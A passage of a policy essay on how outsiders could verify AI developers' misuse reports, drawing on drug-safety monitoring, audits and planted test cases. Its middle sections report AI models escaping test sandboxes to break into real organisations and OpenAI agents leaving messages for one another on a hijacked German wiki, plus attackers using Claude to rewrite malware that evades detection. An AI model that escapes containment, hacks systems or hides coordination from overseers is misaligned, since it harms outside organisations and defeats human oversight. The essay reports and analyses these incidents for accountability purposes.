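The drug does better in the totals, even though it does worse in both trials, because most of the people who took it were healthier to begin with. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results.

Their result was still fragile. The confidence interval for heart attacks ran from 3% to 98% higher odds, and a few more heart attacks in the comparison group could have erased the difference. Their method also left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Other statisticians included these trials and found smaller increases that chance could explain.

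GSK pointed to RECORD, its own trial of 4,447 patients. The results, published in 2009, showed no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart and circulatory disease, though heart failure was about twice as common. An FDA reviewer then complained that the trial's staff had handled some cases in ways that favoured Avandia. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it. Researchers at Duke University later re-examined RECORD's cases and reached much the same result, so the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

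In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues published an analysis in *The BMJ* that used GSK's data on individual patients, which the company had by then agreed to share. These data included more heart attacks than the summaries did. The odds of a heart attack, heart failure or death were about a third higher with Avandia, mainly because of heart failure. For heart attacks alone, the estimated increase was 17%, but the uncertainty interval included no effect. Nissen and Wolski had found a real reason for concern but probably overestimated the risk of heart attack.

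GSK had less excuse for what it failed to report. It had calculated a similar increase in heart problems and given the analysis to the FDA in 2006, but Avandia's American label did not change until after Nissen and Wolski published theirs. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to leaving certain safety data on the drug out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, including two studies it had undertaken because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. It paid a fine of about $243 million for this, as part of a $3 billion settlement that mostly concerned other conduct. The plea established that GSK withheld data it had to report, but not that Avandia causes heart attacks.

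### Mediator

The French company Servier sold Mediator from 1976 to 2009, officially for overweight people with diabetes, though many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. About five million people took it. The body turns part of the drug into norfenfluramine. It makes the same substance from two diet drugs that manufacturers withdrew in 1997 because they damaged heart valves. In 1999, a cardiologist in Marseille reported a damaged valve in a patient taking Mediator, but French regulators left the drug on sale for another ten years.

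Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at a hospital in Brest, became suspicious of Mediator after treating patients who had taken it. She and her colleagues searched the hospital's records for patients with a leaking mitral valve, one of the heart's four valves. They compared 27 patients whose leak had no known cause with 54 whose leak had a known cause. Of the 27, 19 had taken Mediator, compared with three of the 54. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of a similar diet drug, the odds of having taken Mediator were 17 times as high among patients with an unexplained leak (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83).

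A study of 81 patients at one hospital could easily exaggerate an effect, but France's national health insurer could check the result. Alain Weill and colleagues at the insurer examined the records of just over one million people with diabetes, about 43,000 of whom had received Mediator in 2006. Over the next two years, the Mediator patients were admitted to hospital with leaking heart valves about three times as often as the others, and had valve replacements about four times as often. Regulators had both sets of findings when they suspended the drug in November 2009. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the regulator for acting too slowly.

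Frachon noticed the pattern because she knew her patients, and the insurer could test it because its records also covered patients whose doctors had never suspected Mediator.

### Sentinel

Graham and Weill each had to set up a special study. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for answering such questions routinely and to have it cover 100 million people by 2012. The FDA began with a pilot and launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016.

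Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records but convert them to a common format. For example, when the FDA wants to know whether a new drug causes more strokes than an old one, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to each organisation. The organisations run it on their own computers and return summary results rather than patients' full records. The centre then combines the results, and the manufacturer plays no part in the process.

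Sentinel can show when a large number of reports is misleading. After dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A comparison in the pilot system found that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of warfarin, the drug it was replacing. Doctors had apparently been more likely to report bleeding from dabigatran because they considered bleeding from warfarin routine. But this quick comparison did little to adjust for differences between the two groups. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients adjusted for them and found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the stomach and bowel.

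Insurance records also miss harm that does not lead to treatment. A patient who has nightmares and stops taking a drug may never be recorded as a psychiatric case. The FDA used Sentinel to check whether the asthma drug montelukast caused psychiatric problems, and found no increase in hospital admissions for depression or self-harm. It still gave the drug its strongest type of warning in 2020, partly because of reports from patients and doctors.

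So far Sentinel has mostly tested existing suspicions. In a 2022 paper in *The BMJ*, Sanket Dhodapkar and colleagues looked at possible dangers that the FDA had identified from FAERS reports in 2014 and 2015. They found no published Sentinel analysis that had confirmed any of the dangers that led the agency to act. Sentinel would probably have been more useful for Vioxx, since most people who survive a heart attack go to hospital.

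### Who else can see AI misuse

No organisation has built an equivalent of Sentinel, the FDA's drug safety monitoring system, for AI misuse. Several kinds of outsider see part of what happens, but few can see both the harm and that a model was used.

| Source | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The break-in, fraud or harassment, and the damage | Whether the attacker used AI, and whose |
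| Security companies | Malicious programs, attackers' servers and attacks on many customers | What the attacker typed into a model |
| Other developers | The same people's activity on their own models | Activity on a competitor's model |
| Police | Seized phones and computers, and records they can demand from developers | Crimes that nobody reports |
| Journalists and researchers | Public posts, leaks and court documents | Private conversations, unless somebody shares them |
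| Incident databases | What news reports contain | Events that journalists have not covered |

A case from September 2026 shows how much the evidence available to outsiders can vary. Anthropic described criminals, probably linked to a group called ShinyHunters, who stole companies' data and threatened to publish it. They also stole AI access keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, and used one to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The key's owner could have noticed unexplained AI use on its account. The organisations under attack could see the break-ins but had no direct way to tell that the attackers were using a model.

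Outsiders can measure misuse more easily when the model's output is public. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images per hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot.

The best-known collection of such events, the AI Incident Database, merges news stories about the same event into one entry. The number of incidents it recorded rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the growth partly reflects more attention from journalists, so these figures, like a rising number of reports to the FDA, may not show how much harm has increased.

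The developer of the AI model involved is also unknown in more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023, because a victim can show a journalist a fake video without knowing which program made it.

### Where outsiders and a developer described the same attack

The most useful overlap so far concerns a Russian espionage campaign against hotel guests. On 31 July 2026, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described a group that tampered with Wi-Fi networks in hotels and similar places in several countries. When guests connected, the group sent some of them to fake sign-in pages or fake software updates. The updates installed programs that could steal passwords, read files and record sound and video. Microsoft linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

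Anthropic's September report described what appears to be the same operation from the attackers' side. The attackers had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and were looking for people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. They used Claude to build their tools and to rewrite any program that security software had begun to recognise. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had already published the method.

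The technical details also agree. Microsoft found a malicious program that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's programs includes one called CloudSyncSvc. Both companies describe programs that stop a victim's computer from receiving security updates. It is very unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misunderstood this case.

Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its account is not fully independent. It says the group used AI in a significant portion of its operations, but some of the evidence for that may have come from the two developers. Its own technical evidence of AI use is modest. Microsoft thought AI might have helped write one program because the explanatory comments were so full and consistent, but careful human programmers also write comments.

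Another security company, ReliaQuest, had reported part of the campaign on 23 July, more than a week before Microsoft. Its report is further evidence that the attacks happened but, like Microsoft's, it can't confirm how much work Claude did. When companies share information about such cases, the cases are also unsuitable for capture-recapture, unless each company records how it first learned of them.

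### The Hugging Face incident as a test of disclosure

Misuse reports let a developer describe how it caught other people misusing its models. In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to disclose about its own mistakes after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. No customer had asked the models to do this, so the incident was a failure of internal testing rather than misuse, but it shows how a developer behaves when the facts are embarrassing.

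Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure earlier that month. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

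The two announcements were only five days apart, but OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disclosed in its August report that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that staff had decided not to stop the test. About a month before that alert, an internal team had seen models reach the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The report counts in OpenAI's favour because Hugging Face could not have discovered those dates from its own records, but OpenAI published it only after the incident had become public.

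The disclosure also led a competitor, Anthropic, to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its test runs on 23 July and found six, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. These runs affected three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic could reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

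Anthropic's post gives readers the denominator that its misuse reports lack. It also shows how little one can rely on victims to notice and report attacks. Hugging Face builds AI systems and used them to detect the attack, but two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. If Hugging Face had also missed the attack on its systems, Anthropic might not have looked when it did.

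Meta and Google were less forthcoming. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its AI model had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), but The Information, a technology news site, had already reported the incident (Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to the programmer Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such incidents.

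| Event | When the developer knew | When the public learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | By 21 July | 16 July (the attack) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI its role |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| Meta's model breaks into another company | Late July | 5 August | The Information reported it, then Meta confirmed it |
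| Google's model breaks into three companies | Late July | 18 September | A newspaper asked, then Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI's models take over a German website | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters revealed it |

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened during tests run by a company called Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers about the breaches in late July and later confirmed that these and another breach, which OpenAI had disclosed, were part of the same issue. The developers therefore had similar news at about the same time, but Anthropic published within a week of finding its cases, while Google waited about seven weeks.

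Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It told reporters that Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it recognised that it was in a real company's systems. Google was applying a threshold it had set itself, in a case where disclosure could damage its reputation, much as OpenAI did when it decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. California's SB 53 left such decisions to the companies, since it didn't even cover the Hugging Face attack.

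The last event in the table is the clearest example of outsiders finding something a developer had kept quiet. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and other researchers searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI models. They found a German wiki (a website anyone can edit) where OpenAI's models had been leaving messages for one another since May. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

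The researchers could find these messages because the wiki kept a public history of its edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then suddenly got roughly 17,000 posts. Many users had chosen names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged the incident and the need for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

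Other website owners could then look for the same thing. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found activity by OpenAI's models on its sites, including test edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

Incident databases recorded the wiki case poorly. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the event to spring 2024, while another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), puts its start in May 2023. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. A count of these entries would give three incidents instead of one, two of them in the wrong year.

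### The records that nobody else holds

All these discoveries depended on traces that the models left on other people's computers, but ordinary misuse often leaves no such trace. When a fraudster copies a letter from a chatbot into his own email account, only the developer has a record of how he wrote it.

Kaiser's files were valuable because they recorded each prescription before anyone knew which patients would have heart attacks, and because they included patients who stayed healthy and those whose doctors never suspected Vioxx. For AI misuse, the corresponding information is split between developers, who know what users asked their models but seldom what happened afterwards, and banks, insurers and the police, who know about the damage but seldom whether the offender used AI.

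Misuse reports can't show whether fraudsters who use AI steal more than those who don't, because the reports include only AI users, and only those a developer caught. Complaints to banks would provide a much broader list of frauds, but not the offenders' methods. Police could learn some of those methods by examining the phones and computers of people they had arrested, but the most skilful fraudsters may never be arrested.

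Cloud companies that offer other developers' models come closest to Kaiser's position, because they can hold records of use that the developer does not. But they earn money from the models, and they don't store requests made under zero data retention. There is no lasting record of how people use AI that is held by someone other than the developer, includes users nobody has caught, and lets researchers link use to later harm.

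## Ways to verify misuse reports independently

Developers hold the only record of most misuse, so outsiders can check a misuse report only by seeing that record or by testing the developer without it. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to do this, and other industries have tried most of them in some form.

### A government database of standard case reports

The simplest proposal is for developers to fill in a form for every misuse case above a certain level of seriousness and send it to a public agency, which would remove identifying details and publish the rest. The form should record a permanent case number, the model's name, the type of harm, when the misuse began, and when the developer noticed it, acted on it and reported it. The agency would not need access to the developer's systems.

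In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) compared 11 American reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars, computer security and AI. All 11 give the public at least some access to the data, whereas the three state AI laws provide only for yearly summaries. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that AI developers be legally required to report a narrow set of severe events, and that anyone, including users and businesses that build on the models, be able to report other events voluntarily.

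A database like this would be most useful for checking timeliness. Researchers could calculate each developer's reporting delays, as Ma and colleagues did for drug companies, and could look for patterns across all reported cases instead of the few that a developer finds interesting. But developers would still write the reports, so the agency could not tell from a report whether it was true or how many other cases the developer had left out.

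Reports from other people would help with both problems. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, rail and aviation. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the American aviation regulator. By comparison, about 6% of adverse drug reactions were reported in the median study. Most of the wildlife collision reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed.

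Reporting of AI misuse is unlikely to reach the 91% seen in aviation, because fraud victims rarely notice that a chatbot was involved, whereas pilots usually notice a bird strike. The aviation figures still show how a second source of reports can add cases and corroborate existing ones.

The main objection is again the number of poor reports, which is why Gailmard and colleagues would start with severe events and widen the criteria later. That is sensible if the initial criteria produce enough reports to learn from, but California's definition of a critical safety incident is probably too narrow to do so. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, concludes that the state will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

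The reports would also need a denominator, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could file a quarterly report of how many accounts were active, how many their classifiers flagged, how many a person investigated and how many they banned, with a breakdown by type of misuse.

The cost to government depends mainly on how many people it hires to read the reports. Stanford HAI argues that such a system need not require a new agency or massive spending, because officials can start small and work with partners. But the federal body responsible for AI safety in 2024 had a budget of only $10 million that year, which would not pay for many investigators on top of its other work.

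### Audits of published figures

An audit is an examination by an independent party appointed by the company or under the law. Unlike a drug inspector, an auditor usually has no legal power to search for records the company hasn't mentioned. The narrowest audits check whether the company calculated its published numbers correctly.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned an audit of its quarterly figures on harmful posts. It promised the audit in August 2020 and published the result in May 2022. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, the accounting firm EY had full access to the data it needed and to dozens of employees. It recalculated figures, questioned staff and examined the systems that produced the numbers. In an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022),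 EY concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

EY also said it gave no assurance about Meta's rules or about how Meta identified and labelled the posts that broke them. Meta reported acting on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook that quarter. The audit supports that count, but it doesn't show how many of those posts were correctly labelled as hate speech.

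Meta found 95.9% of that hate speech before any user reported it. This figure leaves out posts that neither Meta nor its users noticed, so it doesn't measure the share of all hate speech on Facebook that Meta found. Similarly, Anthropic itself found seven of the nine influence operations, but that count leaves out any operations nobody found.

To estimate what it misses, Meta samples post views and has at least two people judge each one, with a third to settle disagreements. It estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. An AI developer could sample conversations in the same way, and an auditor could check the method. But rare misuse would require a very large sample. If one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 conversations, nearly all of them private and innocent, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one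 case.

**Audits required by law.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19, published in late 2024. They show that published figures can be wrong even when the law requires them and the company knows an auditor is coming:

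- At the fashion retailer Zalando, auditors applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published.
- LinkedIn had not documented the systems and steps that produced its figures, so its auditors could not tell whether they were right.
- YouTube sent 14% of its records of moderation decisions to the EU's public database later than the four days its auditors used as a benchmark.

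The audits also missed discrepancies. The social network X reported 19,828 automated decisions to enforce its terms of service, but the public database had no record of any automated decision by X. X's auditor still found that X had met its duty to submit those records. Academics noticed the mismatch by comparing the two public sources, a check that Zornetta says few of the auditors performed systematically. This is a good reason to have a public database as well as audits.

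In the second round, a year later, 19 platforms received negative opinions and only one received a fully positive opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors are evidently willing to criticise the companies that pay them, at least for failing to follow procedures or keep documents.

### Audits of case files

An auditor has to read the case files to check whether misuse reports are true and whether the developer withheld cases it should have reported. The auditor would take a random sample of closed cases, including those the developer dismissed, and judge each one again without seeing the developer's decision. Most of the evidence is in the user's account history, so the auditor needs the original conversations as well as the investigator's summary.

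Suppose an auditor re-examines 300 randomly chosen closed cases and finds none that the developer wrongly withheld. The sample could have missed some, so the true rate of wrongly withheld cases, p, may still be above zero. The chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a rate above 1% would make the auditor's result unlikely. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, which here is 3/300, or 1%.

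The result is reassuring but still allows for many mistakes. If the developer closed 50,000 cases that year, a 1% error rate would mean 500 wrongly withheld reports. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 files. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong decision. An auditor who spots half of them can conclude only that the rate is probably below 2%.

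An auditor may also learn little about the most serious cases from a sample of all cases. If 1% of the closed cases involve threats of violence, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Finding no mistakes in three cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 63%. An auditor who cares about decisions like the one OpenAI made before the Tumbler Ridge shooting should therefore draw a separate sample of violent threats and judge them without hindsight.

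A large company can afford this work. If two reviewers each spend two hours on a file at $200 an hour, reviewing 300 files costs $240,000 and reviewing 3,000 costs $2.4 million. These prices are invented, and preparing the data securely could cost more than reading it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of leading AI developers that would cover misuse along with other risks. Auditors would see confidential records and interview staff, sometimes on the company's premises under strict secrecy agreements. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice in AI, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers soon be audited at the second level. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest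 level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

For the next few years, auditors will be better at finding mistakes than at finding files a developer has hidden, though a legal duty to keep records would make hiding them riskier. An audit of case files also can't include misuse for which nobody opened a file. The sample of 300 comes from closed cases, so the 1% limit applies only to misuse that the developer noticed and investigated in that period, under the rules it used at the time. The Roche case shows how much this can leave out. Finding misuse that never became a case requires a different kind of test.

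### Planted test cases

Airports already test screeners with X-ray machines that can insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags. Undercover checks are tougher because they test the whole checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

An independent team would test an AI developer by opening ordinary accounts and imitating people misusing the model. A few of the developer's senior employees would know about the test, but the people who review alerts would not. Before starting, the team would give a third party a sealed list of its accounts, so that neither side could later change what counted as a test. The team would then compare the list with the accounts the developer flagged, investigated and banned.

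A major advantage of this method is that testers need very little access to the developer's records. They need the developer's permission, because they will break its rules, and enough money to make their accounts convincing. Some testers should reach the model through resellers and cloud companies, where the developer may see less of what users do. Someone also has to intercept any referral to the police before officers act on it.

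Suppose the developer detects 40 of 50 planted cases. Its sensitivity, the share of such cases it catches, is 80%. Chance could easily have moved the result by a few cases in either direction, and the 95% range is roughly 67% to 89%, using a standard formula called the Wilson interval. Doubling the number of tests would narrow the range by less than half.

Dividing the number of detected cases by the sensitivity gives an estimate of the total. If the developer found 400 real operations of the same kind that year, the best estimate of the true number is 400/0.80, or 500, with a range of about 450 to 600 after allowing for uncertainty in the test. Repeating the test each year would help to distinguish growth in misuse from better detection.

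A detection rate estimated from planted cases is reliable only if real misusers behave like the testers. Suppose a developer catches 80% of the misuse that resembles the planted cases, but only 10% of the misuse that uses methods the testers never thought of. If 40% of real misuse is the first kind and 60% is the second, the developer's overall detection rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. Planting more cases of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more precise but no closer to 38%.

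Testers and developers read the same misuse reports and so often know about the same methods, which means this error is likely to make the developer look better than it should. Testers could reduce the error by copying methods from cases that outsiders found first, such as the Central African radio operation that Anthropic learned about from a tip. They should also write some test cases that split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, though no test can include a method that only its inventor knows.

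A developer could catch every planted case by flagging more people. The testers should therefore add harmless accounts that look suspicious, such as a novelist planning a fictional murder or a researcher asking about venoms, and publish how many of them the developer wrongly flagged. Together, the two figures would distinguish a developer that catches 95% of planted cases but also bans half the novelists from one that catches 80% and bans none.

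The most dangerous subjects pose a more serious problem, because a tester who poses as a bioterrorist might receive real instructions for making a weapon, which somebody would then have to keep secure. For biology, testers could plant requests that resemble dangerous ones but aren't usable, though this would make the tests less realistic. For fraud, influence operations and violent threats, they can run realistic tests as long as they send nothing to real victims.

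### A clearing house for matching cases

One person can misuse several companies' models in the same week. A clearing house would receive records of cases from developers, security companies, banks and perhaps the police, look for matches, and tell the companies concerned. It would also record when each company first knew about a case, and whether the company found the case itself or received a tip.

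The clearing house would match details such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. Companies could send these in scrambled form, so that the same address always produces the same code but nobody can read the address directly from the code. Ordinary scrambling would not protect phone numbers, because an attacker could scramble every possible number and compare the results, so the companies would also need a secret key. If the clearing house is meant to learn only the codes, it should not hold that key.

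A case is more credible when two companies' independently collected evidence matches, as in Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts of the hotel attacks. Matching reports also corrects double counting. If three developers each report 100 scam operations, but 80 of the entries duplicate others, the reports cover 220 operations, not 300. The clearing house could also use the overlap for a capture-recapture estimate, since it would know which cases began as tips.

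In April 2026, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to share information about Chinese competitors that extract their models' outputs. The companies understandably cooperated first on a threat to their own business, but this sharing doesn't help fraud victims or show the public how complete any company's reports are.

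In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that cybersecurity companies have more experience sharing threat intelligence and that AI developers could learn from them. It also describes legal uncertainty about what companies may share as an obstacle and calls for clearer protections. The White House recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats in July 2025. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates continuous sharing of this kind from formal reports to a government body. The distinction matters because a clearing house that serves only its members can help them catch misuse without informing outsiders. To make misuse reports more trustworthy, it would have to publish totals or give them to a regulator.

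The strongest reason for caution is that if every developer acts on a shared list, a person wrongly banned from one chatbot could be banned from all of them. The clearing house can limit this risk by passing on a match as a reason to investigate, with each company required to find evidence on its own service before it acts. It should also delete a record and notify its members when a user wins an appeal. Sharing customer information between rivals raises concerns under competition law because they can misuse it, so someone other than the developers should run the system.

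### Secure access for researchers

Auditors answer the questions in their contract. Researchers can ask new ones, including whether a developer has drawn the right conclusions from its cases.

The study of 832 banned accounts is an obvious one to check independently, because the rise in the share of riskier users might reflect how Anthropic selected the accounts. Outside researchers could take a random sample of all the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking in each half of the year, score them without knowing the dates, and see whether the share still rose. They would need the original records and the total number of bans, but not the users' names.

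Outside researchers could check a developer's misuse reports against its records in a secure room or on a computer from which they can take only approved results. If the records are too sensitive for that, the researchers could write a program for the developer to run and receive only totals, as the FDA does in Sentinel, its drug safety monitoring system. An independent body should choose the researchers. The developer should be able to ask them to remove personal data or security secrets from a paper, but not unwelcome findings.

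Gailmard and colleagues point to RADAR, a partnership between academics and drug regulators that began in 1998. Its researchers investigated individual cases and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed. Their work led to FDA warnings and changes to drug labels. The partnership is encouraging because the academics helped even though the regulator already had a large database and legal powers.

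Researchers who rely on a company's data can be misled by what it leaves out. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics omitted about half of its American users. An Italian researcher had found the problem by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. Without that report, the academics might have kept using the faulty data. An auditor could reduce this risk by certifying that a dataset is complete before researchers receive it.

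Companies may resist giving access even when a law requires it. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to certain platform data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for failures that included obstructing this access. X's first auditor had found that the company complied with the access requirement.

### Protected channels for employees and outsiders

An employee may know that a developer closed a case too early or left an embarrassing one out of its report. Sampling cannot replace that knowledge, because the employee can tell an official which file to ask for. The FDA learned of Bayer's undisclosed study from a researcher who had worked on it.

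Aviation has a well-developed channel for people who are afraid to speak, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots and others can use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA keeps their identities confidential, and people who report promptly get some protection from penalties such as losing their licence. Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

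Wei and Heim explain that it helps to keep such a channel separate from the regulator. They suggest one reporting system for learning from mistakes and another for punishing them, because a single system seldom does both well. People who expect a fine will not volunteer information. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants.

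*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, recommended protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, adverse event reporting and outside evaluation. SB 53 adopted part of this advice. It protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. An investigator who believed the company should have warned the police about one violent user would probably not be protected, because the danger would not be catastrophic and SB 53 does not require a warning.

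A channel for misuse reports would therefore need to cover a wider group of employees and any serious case that the developer appears to have hidden or described inaccurately. Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones because officials can ask follow-up questions. Neither kind is entirely safe for the employee, because if only five people worked on a case, their employer may guess who reported it.

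Outside researchers also need protection. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to act like a fraudster, and may lose their account or be threatened with legal action. Bommasani and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are promises that developers or the law will not punish good-faith testing. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for people who follow established good practice, but warn against protection so broad that nobody is liable when testing causes harm.

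Companies may fear that a resentful employee will make false accusations or leak users' conversations. Both could happen, so the reporting channel should lead to an official who can check the claim, and it should not protect anyone who publishes private chats. The official also needs the power to obtain the company's file on the case. Otherwise, a dispute may go unresolved, like the one over OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

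### Objections to outside verification in general

Few users would want an auditor to read their conversations, and how much verification intrudes on their privacy depends heavily on the method. Planted cases expose no real users. An audit of 300 closed files exposes 300 people whom the developer's staff have already investigated, while a random sample large enough to estimate rare misuse exposes hundreds of thousands who have done nothing suspicious. Auditors should normally begin with planted cases and closed files.

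Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share directly. This might protect users, but an auditor who reads summaries written by the developer's model still relies on the developer. The auditor could compare a small number of summaries with the originals, or use a different model. For customers with zero data retention there may be no originals, so planted cases may be the only practical check.

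Some details in a misuse report could help attackers. If a report revealed that a developer catches 95% of requests for malicious software, but only 30% when the user splits the work into small tasks, criminals would learn to split up their requests. The auditor could instead publish one overall figure and give the breakdown to the developer and a regulator. This would also hide the weakness from honest readers, so the auditor should publish the details after the developer has had a reasonable time to fix it. Security researchers already handle software flaws in much the same way.

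A company that pays its own auditor can replace it after a critical audit, as X did. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one of the 19 to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to carry out the recommendations and replaced FTI with BDO. Following guidance from an industry group to which it belonged, BDO gave no opinion on the matters that the Commission was investigating. X was entitled to change auditors, and there was a legal argument for staying silent during an investigation, but the public lost an independent opinion on the subjects where it had most reason to want one.

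European law already forbids audit fees that depend on the result, and bars auditors who have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. These rules don't stop a company from choosing the audit firm it expects to be most lenient. A regulator could prevent that by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from careless firms, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditing firms.

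The waiting period matters because few people have the necessary expertise. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't discredit the report, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to soften criticism of that developer.

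**Cost to small developers.** A fixed cost of $240,000 is trivial for OpenAI but could equal a year's salary for two engineers at a start-up. The Digital Services Act addresses this by requiring audits of only the largest platforms. Zornetta objects that smaller platforms' figures then go unchecked, even though those companies may have fewer staff to make sure the figures are right. Misusers can also move to a model that nobody examines.

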